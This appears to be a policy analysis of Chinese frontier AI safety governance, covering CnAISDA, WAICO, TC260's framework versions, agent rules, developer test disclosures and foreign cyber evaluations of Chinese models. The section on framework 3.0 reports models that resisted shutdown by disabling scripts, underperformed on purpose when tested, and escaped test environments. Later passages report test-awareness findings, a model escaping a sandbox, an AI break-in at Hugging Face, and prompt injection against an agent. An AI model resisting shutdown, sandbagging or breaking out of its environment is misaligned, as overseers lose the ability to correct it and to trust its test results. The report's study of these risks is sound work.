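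On 18 July 2026, during the World AI Conference, CnAISDA held a closed evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, reports more than 70 participants, including delegates from the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. Yao named misuse, loss of control during long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the three main risks. He also described a Tsinghua team's progress in automating safety tests. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scheme for grading AI systems' safety capability.

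CnAISDA's members did the technical work that was presented. The organisers promised that CnAISDA would advance research on testing and promote standards, which would take it beyond diplomacy. But according to the Asia Society briefing, written shortly before the meeting, the network itself did not test or evaluate models.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's leaders have given much more attention to another body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that November. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create WAICO, with its headquarters in Shanghai. Xi announced it the next day at the World AI Conference, in a speech that Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) covers.

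Unlike CnAISDA, which is a network of research bodies, WAICO is an organisation of governments. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as independent and committed to the purposes of the UN Charter, but it operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Twelve of the founders are Asian and ten are African, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela and Russia.

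The agreement mentions safety, but WAICO seems likely to deal mainly with access to AI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes WAICO as an initiative for infrastructure and skills in developing countries. When WAICO launched, Xi offered 5,000 AI training places over five years. In August, Graylin was still waiting for its first substantive work programme and for a sign that any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, wanted to become an observer.

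Some see WAICO as an attempt to set standards and make poorer countries dependent on Chinese technology before the United Nations agrees on anything binding. Others point out that its work on training and computing power closely matches a fund the UN secretary-general has proposed, so the two could work together. Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, thinks China's offer is more attractive to developing countries than most of its similar earlier efforts, but she wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that it is gaining ground.

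Geopolitechs predicted in September 2025 that WAICO would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance abroad. WAICO is now certainly more prestigious than CnAISDA, since heads of government promote it and foreign ministers can sign its documents. China's quieter presence in India doesn't clearly support the prediction, because its speech there didn't mention WAICO either.

WAICO is less suited to the technical side of CnAISDA's work. No major Western democracy was a founding member, so it would be an odd place for the Shanghai AI Laboratory to compare hacking tests with Britain's institute. CnAISDA was still bringing British and American visitors together with Chinese testers two days after the signing. WAICO has probably displaced CnAISDA as the public face of Chinese AI diplomacy, but not yet as a meeting place for specialists.

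### Who would act on a dangerous result?

Singer and colleagues count CnAISDA as a victory for a small group of experts who had warned about catastrophic risks for years while the government prioritised growth. It gives those experts a recognised voice and foreign institutes an obvious organisation to contact. Singer and colleagues expect its influence to come mainly through its members, whose standing has risen. The British institute had already approached Chinese organisations before the launch, and Singapore had worked with BAAI to find weaknesses in models by attacking them.

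Contact is harder for Americans. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but technical discussions of AI can come close enough to technology transfer to make people cautious.

The Asia Society briefing focuses more on China's domestic institutions and finds no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. The CAC, the industry ministry, the police and state security ministries, and the planning agency each hold some powers over AI, while the research bodies that can test models have no authority to act on their findings. The briefing calls this an "expertise-authority gap".

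Suppose the Shanghai AI Laboratory discovered that a company's unreleased model could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen. CnAISDA could convene its experts but couldn't order the company to delay the release. The CAC could refuse to register a public chatbot, but its rules exempt the open release of model weights. The experts would probably have to persuade senior officials to step in. Yao or Xue might well get a hearing, which is an advantage of having such people in the network, but that is a poor substitute for an agency already responsible for intervening.

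The American system is fragmented too. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its test reports while the government implemented a new executive order. The order sets up secret tests of models' hacking abilities and asks developers for up to 30 days' access before release, but taking part is voluntary. The national cyber director's office, the National Security Agency and the Treasury all want a say, and the Energy Department runs its own classified tests for nuclear risks.

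Even so, several American agencies test frontier models with inside access to them, and argue over which agency should lead. CnAISDA's member institutions include capable testers, but there is much less evidence that they have that kind of access to companies' models. The American and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, and the Asia Society briefing suggests that these could push Beijing to give the work, and some real authority, to a smaller group of CnAISDA's members.

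## How do official standards deal with frontier risks?

CnAISDA's experts can warn about a dangerous model, but other bodies write the rules Chinese companies work under. Much of the technical detail in those rules comes from the committee TC260. Every September since 2024, it has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, probably the fullest official Chinese account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. None of the three versions is binding, but some of the committee's other documents are, and several of them grew out of the framework.

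### How a standard becomes a duty

TC260 belongs to the Standardization Administration of China and does its AI work under the guidance of the CAC. National standards coded GB are mandatory, and those coded GB/T are recommended. A commercial compliance guide, Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), identifies four standards that took effect in 2025 as the core of compliance for generative AI services. Only one, on labelling AI-made content, is mandatory.

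Labelling quickly went from a suggestion to an enforceable duty. In the first version of the framework, TC260 asked for standards and regulations on labels for AI output. Four months later, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the framework (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). The mandatory labelling standard took effect on 1 September 2025. In 2026, the CAC penalised apps that broke the labelling rules, including Jianying and Jimeng AI (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). But labelling was an easy case, because it is much easier to check whether a video has a label than whether a model would resist an order to shut down.

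A recommended standard can become binding in practice if officials use it to judge registration applications, because a company needs the CAC's approval before it offers the public a chatbot. For this reason, Tech Jacks Solutions describes the standards as setting pass/fail thresholds.

Procurement can also make a recommended standard binding. If a state-owned bank writes the standard into its tender, the winning bidder must follow it under the contract. Industry groups can help buyers decide what to ask for. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggests that such groups collect case studies for client organisations. Tang adds that they could bring users and security firms together to write group standards, some of which might later become industry or national standards.

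TC260 drafts with help from outside organisations. The acknowledgements in the framework's second version list research laboratories and universities, as well as Alibaba and Huawei. Ten days after releasing that version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a national standard on grading AI risks. Companies can therefore help write standards they may later have to meet, which makes the standards more practical but also gives companies a chance to weaken them.

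Until 2026, a TC260 group for emerging technologies handled AI safety along with subjects such as quantum computing. On 20 March, TC260 announced a separate AI safety working group, WG9, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou asked for work on anticipating frontier risks and on ways for countries to recognise each other's test results, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. The priorities TC260 published on 4 April were more ordinary: grading applications, assessing the maturity of companies' security, human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails and data protection. Several of these could cover frontier risks, but none is specifically about them. Concordia AI has since joined the group, so at least one independent organisation that worries about catastrophic risks helps with the drafting.

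### The first two versions of the framework

TC260 released version 1.0 of its framework on 9 September 2024, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. TC260 divided AI risks into those inherent in the technology and those from its use. It listed loss of control last in the second group, as an ethical risk that might arise in the future. It warned that AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The technical measures it proposed for ethical risks were screening data and outputs for discrimination and emergency controls for AI in key sectors. These controls might help against a system that had escaped control, but TC260 did not propose tests for power-seeking or self-replication.

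Version 1.0 was more practical about weapons. It warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It called on developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of their training sets and get better at tracing what customers used their systems for. It addressed open-weight models only indirectly, by warning that flaws in a foundation model pass to the products that others build on it, and it had no separate entry for agents.

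In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities passed "a certain threshold", as well as those in specific industries. This went further than current Chinese rules, but TC260 gave no number for the threshold, so nobody could tell which models it covered. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* still credited the framework with "substantial treatment" of frontier risks.

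Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It added a third class, derivative risks, which covers wider effects such as job losses and demand for energy. It also described loss of control in more detail, with a new scenario. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, an AI system in this scenario made a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquired resources, copied itself and sought power. TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to China Daily.

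The second version also had more specific remedies. Humans were to keep the final decision at critical stages, and operators were to have "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. These would help against a malfunctioning system on the operator's own computers, but would be much less useful in TC260's scenario, in which the AI has already copied itself and acquired outside resources. TC260 also issued a guide to AI emergencies that September, but it mentions frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China.

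On weapons, version 2.0 warned that terrorists could gain dangerous knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. One remedy was again to keep sensitive material out of the training data, but that doesn't stop a model from looking it up.

According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. It warned that criminals could use them to train "malicious models" more easily and that their defects could spread to anything built on them. It proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how defects spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. A better assessment might persuade a developer not to release a model, but version 2.0 did not specify what result should stop a release.

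### What version 3.0 adds

TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national Cybersecurity Week. The drafters included a research academy for internet policy and the CAC's data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes early signs that AI is speeding up its own development, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It warns that people need to watch whether the pace and direction of this development will go beyond what they can foresee and control. It does not specify a level of self-improvement at which a developer should stop.

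Version 3.0 keeps the three classes of risk. Inherent risks come from models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks arise when people use or misuse AI, and derivative risks affect society, culture, ethics and the environment. Loss of control now appears in all three. A model that behaves in unexpected ways is an inherent risk, an agent that attacks computers on its own initiative is an application risk, and AI that escapes human control altogether is a derivative risk.

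In 2024, TC260 treated loss of control as a possible future risk. In 2026, it listed unexpected autonomous behaviour among model faults, alongside false statements and weak safety training. This is a bigger change than the new wording of the principles. Such behaviour could include taking permissions or outside resources without authorisation, getting around safeguards, deceiving testers, hiding abilities or refusing a user's instructions.

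A separate box gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, in some cases by changing or disabling the script that would have shut them down. Others realised they were being tested and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of their test environments to improve their scores and entered real systems. The drafters do not name the models. They acknowledge that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a system and casts doubt on the results of safety tests. This is a problem for the framework, which relies on testing to decide how dangerous a system is.

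The principle of preventing loss of control now mentions agents. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. Xi Jinping had asked for much the same at the World AI Conference two months earlier. The drafters also promise to study common guidelines for catastrophic risks, which suggests that they don't think adequate ones exist yet. Promoting innovation is still the "first priority" in the introduction to the principles.

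Version 3.0 criticises the safety of both closed and open models. The developer of a closed model sets its safety rules alone, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users can't adjust them. People can weaken or remove the safeguards of an open model, and its developer can't repair every copy. The problems with open models are more serious for catastrophic misuse, since an outside auditor could in principle gain access to a closed model. Reuters reports that Chinese standards envisage outside bodies and security researchers testing open models.

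A section on cybersecurity warns that attackers can launch complex attacks by giving an AI system orders in everyday language, and could even build and spread autonomous cyberweapons. It also covers the risk that an agent pursuing a legitimate task might attack another system without being told to and without any warning.

The most political entry in version 3.0, listed among the inherent risks, says that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the global AI supply chain. It names chips, software, tools and services as vulnerable. Version 1.0 had a similar entry that did not mention services. The entry makes sense given that *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and losing a service overnight could be dangerous for a hospital that depends on it. But it is odd to classify another government's trade policy as a risk inherent in the technology, alongside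 defects in chips and software.

### Grading an agent at a power company

Since version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260 has graded risks by three factors: where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists that version's five risk levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors and has an appendix on grading. According to CNR, it puts more emphasis on matching safety measures to the level of risk.

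A power company could use AI in very different ways. The levels in this table are illustrative judgements, because TC260 leaves it to each industry's regulators to adapt the system.

| What the AI does | Application scenario | Level of intelligence | Scale | Plausible level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about repair manuals | No connection to equipment | Answers questions only | One office | Low |
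| Reads sensors and drafts repair orders for an engineer to approve | Critical infrastructure, with a person in between | Makes plans but can't carry them out | One city | Considerable |
| Opens and closes switches on the grid by itself | Direct control of critical infrastructure | Plans and acts | A whole province | Major or extremely serious |

The third system could go wrong in each of the four ways that version 3.0 lists for agents. An attacker could steal its login details and use its permissions. It could cut power to a hospital after misinterpreting an order to reduce demand. A weather service it consults could send it false data, or someone could tamper with its memory so that it made the same bad decision every day. The company could reduce these risks by limiting which switches the agent can reach, having an engineer approve major changes, and keeping a way to disconnect the agent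 that the agent can't alter.

Grading works reasonably well here because the company knows what the agent will do. It works less well for frontier models before release, since a new open-weight model has no single use and its developer can't know how many people will run it. The test escapes described in version 3.0 happened before anyone had put the models to ordinary use. A small laboratory that used a model to design pathogens would score low on scale, although the possible harm would be enormous. Level of intelligence is the only factor that describes the model itself, and a regulator would have to weight it heavily to catch such cases. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework avoids part of this problem by basing its limits on what a model can do.

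The national grading standard may not fill this gap. SESEC gives the standard's provisional title as a method for grading AI *applications*, and WG9's first priority uses the same term.

### From warnings about OpenClaw to standards for agents

The rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, made agents an urgent issue for Chinese officials in early 2026. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March, the computer emergency centre CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick OpenClaw into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about the agent. TC260 drafted a practice guide on installing, using and removing OpenClaw safely.

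TC260 then published a 90-page report on agents in general. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, identifies 11 threats, and proposes measures against them. Most of the threats are near-term problems, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that spread from one system to another. But the measures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would be useful against loss of control.

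The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. The first is a general security framework, and others cover testing, connections between agents, groups of agents that work together, and the grading of agent applications. National standards won't be enough for agents that deal with foreign agents and services. Geopolitechs reports that Huawei and Lenovo have joined a Linux Foundation association that works on shared protocols for agents, and it considers Chinese participation in such work extremely important.

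DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* summarises the joint guidelines on agents that the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued on 8 May. The guidelines define an agent as an autonomous system that can perceive, remember, make decisions and carry them out. Developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, Reuters reports, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

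Three powerful agencies have accepted the basic concern, but the guidelines are policy guidance and also promote the use of agents. A request to get better at blocking bad behaviour is hard to enforce until a standard defines what is good enough. Users will also find it hard to keep the final say if an agent makes thousands of decisions an hour and they approve them without reading them.

TC260 added more practical guidelines in July, covering the use of agents from assessment to suspension. Companies should have an agent's security assessed before using it, according to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026). Such an assessment could catch the power company's agent before it reached the grid, provided the testers looked for dangerous behaviour as well as ordinary software flaws.

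### What is binding?

Version 3.0 of the framework is not mandatory, says Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Mills is therefore wrong to write that it "mandates" controls. In the Chinese version of the interview, Hangzhou Net's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compares the framework to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Ignoring the framework is not itself illegal, but an official may still use it to judge a company's products.

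| Document | Legal force | What it does about frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, all versions | Voluntary | Describes them and recommends safeguards |
| TC260's agent report and July guidelines | Voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires them | Recommend assessments, limits on autonomy and ways to intervene |
| May 2026 agent guidelines | Government policy guidance | Name loss of control and ask for human decisions |
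| Labelling standard | Mandatory | Does not address them directly |
| Rules on AI companions, in force since July 2026 | Binding | Deal mainly with emotional harm and child protection |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Binding | Require reviews of research before it starts |

The ethics measures come closest to a binding check on frontier research. Committees must review AI projects in advance, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An organisation can pay an outside centre to do a review, but the same centre can't do both reviews of a project. A committee could use the measures to stop a dangerous experiment, but they are a general system of ethics review and set no limit on a model's capabilities.

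China's older binding rules mostly deal with problems other than frontier risks. The 2023 measures on generative AI concentrate on content, algorithms and data protection, according to IAPP. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but AI Safety in China found that the clause added no new legal requirements. Enforcement in 2026 has followed the same pattern, driven mainly by labelling and sector-specific rules, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

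Officials also admit that their testing methods are incomplete. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CNR that the system is meant to combine company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needs regular professional tests that detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components and measure the strength of safety guardrails. Regulators would need such tests before they could turn much of version 3.0 into binding rules.

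European Union law goes further. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to the model itself, whatever products are built with it, even if the developer releases its weights. A Chinese company that offers such a model in the EU has the same duties, although China's own framework only recommends safeguards.

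European developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on that code, illustrates how a developer might write a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. TC260 covers many of the same risks, but Chinese law does not require developers to write such a plan.

The difference is smaller for AI used in particular industries. The power company's agent would probably come under the EU's separate rules for high-risk systems, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the deadlines for those rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

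## Do Chinese developers test their models and act on the results?

Chinese developers publish safety results for very few of their models. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay.

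### What companies have promised

Zhipu AI, now known abroad as Z.ai, was among the first companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to define what level of severe risk they would consider "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They were supposed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Z.ai staff helped write a framework for open-weight models, but it did not come out until November 2026.

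Seventeen firms endorsed similar domestic commitments in December 2024. They agreed to make people responsible for safety, test models before release and be more open about what the models can do. CAICT has a central role in such commitments, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. Both sets of commitments are voluntary, and outsiders can't easily check whether a company has kept them unless it publishes its test results.

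### What companies publish

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for published safety test results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the firm could match results to a specific model for 31 releases, only nine of which had results at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 others. The remaining 13 presumably came with some statement about safety but no result of their own.

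The count weights a minor model from 2021 the same as a flagship from 2026, so the record for the most capable models could be better than 3.6 per cent. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, but according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai published no results on the model's hacking ability, on how well its safeguards worked or on whether attackers could hijack agents built with it. Six months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had credited Z.ai with sharing more about how it assesses risk, though its reviewers thought companies' disclosures still fell short.

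Companies may run tests that they don't publish. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks without releasing the results. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) describes the security assessment for public chatbots as mandatory but "broadly defined". The regulator sees the documents this assessment produces, but they generally aren't made public.

That assessment doesn't guarantee that anyone has looked for dangerous abilities. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, the law scholar Zhang Linghan said that Chinese rules on frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. She said the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government".

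### Tests inside China

In one set of published tests, CAICT examined 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Non-experts who asked for attack code got working code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected less than 40 per cent of advanced prompt attacks. When testers asked them to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted 53.7 per cent of the time. CAICT rated two models high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

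The ratings came too late to affect the models' release. They could still have served as a warning to users, but ChinAI notes that CAICT reports most of its results without naming the models. For example, CAICT says that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output tripled under attack, but not which model it was. CAICT did name DeepSeek-R1 in a joint study with Ant Group, which found that 6 per cent of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories and called this a "new type of content security risk".

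The 2026 round has five categories, including models, AI smartphones, and the platforms on which companies build models. Companies volunteer, so one that expects a bad result can stay out.

The industry ministry's new benchmark looks even less likely to stop a dangerous release. A research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts to help build it in July 2026, so developers may help write their own test. According to Chen, it will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Testers will combine human checks with fuzzing, which feeds a system many unusual inputs to find failures. The benchmark will cover 31 risks, but none of the six headings is about hacking ability or loss of control.

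Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives models a Risk Index in each of four areas: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an early set of findings, reports that the highest index reached by any model rose over a year by 31 per cent for cyber offence, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. The highest index cannot fall, even if later models are safer, because the scores of earlier models still count.

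The trends differed between developers. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout, while those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then fell. The Chinese models were hardly getting less capable, so the index must reflect safeguards as well as ability, and the declines suggest that some Chinese developers had improved their safeguards. But a 50 per cent rise in the index doesn't mean that a disaster has become 50 per cent more likely.

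According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control was stagnating. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and the severalfold rise in risk indices it announced in August came from that version. If the tests or scoring also changed, part of the rise may not reflect changes in the models.

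All such scores are harder to trust when models recognise that they are being tested. Neo Research, a group that studies this problem, found that both Chinese and Western models increasingly detect safety tests. Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest for this awareness, at nearly 80 per cent. Clement Neo, the group's co-founder, says in The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Western laboratories have invested heavily in research on this risk, while Chinese ones have concentrated on capability.

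### What foreign testers found

Open weights let foreign governments test Chinese models without the developer's help. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it matched a model almost seven months older. Overall, the two Chinese models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025.

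Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, so the testers repeated the request until it complied. The Chinese models also cost less to use. One long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack without mentioning a bad purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI also tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded. A model with no safety training would be unlikely to behave like this, so Z.ai had probably done more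 work on safety than it had published.

The British and American institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the model's weights were public. K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this result applies to small and poorly protected companies. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

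Moonshot published the weights four days later. It could have read the assessment as reassuring, since K3 was well behind the leading models, or as a warning about its safeguards. In August the American security company Frontier Security said K3 had escaped from a test environment the company had set up with the British institute's free software, though the model did not go on to attack other companies, according to Insurance Journal (2026). By late October, AI Safety in China was reporting that Kimi had curbed cyber offence.

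### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The model also became much better at turning flaws into working attacks. The education company DeepLearning.AI describes this result as unintended in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The table gives Z.ai's scores.

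| Model | CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | ExploitBench (building attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | – | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |

Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but slower and less successful at exploiting them. In a six-hour test, it completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. The British and American institutes had measured 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 32 per cent for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. These results almost exactly match Z.ai's, which is a good reason to trust its other figures in that column.

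Z.ai said it would release the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Vetted security partners tested the model in the meantime. The company trained the model to reject malicious tasks and used other systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users.

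Most of these protections work only on Z.ai's own service, and the company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, as scheduled. The licence allows commercial use and requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This requirement covers only a few companies, and criminals would ignore it. Z.ai had already released the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which users had been trying under the name Ox Alpha (TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026)).

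The Chinese company Z.ai changed its release plans because of what a model could do. It is much less certain that a bad result could have stopped the release of the weights, because the company publicly announced the timing before the assessments were complete.

Wagner thought the delay showed that Chinese companies were getting more sophisticated at managing the risks of open weights. Z.ai argued that volunteers who maintain free software and small security teams need these tools as much as the large organisations that can get Mythos. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Its best evidence came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails kept American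 models from helping.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took the opposite view. On 17 August he warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement. OpenAI competes with GLM-5.3's developer, and its own models had carried out the Hugging Face break-in, but neither fact makes the warning wrong.

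The DeepLearning.AI article suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat. It notes that Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, in all 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. But K3 is a poor stand-in for GLM-5.3, which scored 22 percentage points higher on the same benchmark.

### The dispute over open weights

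The British institute points out that once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. It also lists benefits: users can keep their data private and rely on a model that no supplier can alter or withdraw, and researchers can do some safety work that is impossible without the weights.

Defenders of open release argue that few people could do much harm with the largest models. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an engineer at Zhipu says that most people lack the computing power to use them on a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the United States, the only country with enough, already has better models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that an attacker also needs skill and a motive. These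 arguments are more convincing for a nationwide campaign than for an attack on one badly protected firm. A long attempt on a simulated company network costs $46, so a criminal can afford to fail many times.

Remler objects to judging Chinese models by how far they are behind American ones. He argues that a model able to run a cyberattack by itself endangers the United States whether or not an American model is better. He also worries that foreign users will come to depend on technology that the Communist Party can influence. He wants the US government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release. This would help companies decide whether to use an open-weight model, but it would come too late to keep the model from attackers.

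Chinese developers have commercial reasons for openness that are unrelated to risk. Zhipu kept its flagship closed in 2024 but reversed that policy after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. Li Zixuan, its product director, said that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's paid online service unless the company was open. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed earlier in 2026, then returned to open weights with Qwen 3.8. Webster thinks Alibaba most likely kept the Qwen 3.6 version closed for business reasons. A Chinese developer's decision to keep a model closed is therefore weak evidence that it thought the model was dangerous.

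The government also benefits from open weights. Cheung and Wang argue that they help China make up for its shortage of computing power, because developers around the world improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run the models offline, on classified data, without relying on a foreign supplier that might cut them off.

Some Chinese scholars nonetheless want limits on open release. At a court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the authorities. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and come under export controls, and technology at the core of national security would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid the release of any model weights that could help people make biological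 or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, Huang's rule would have prohibited the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

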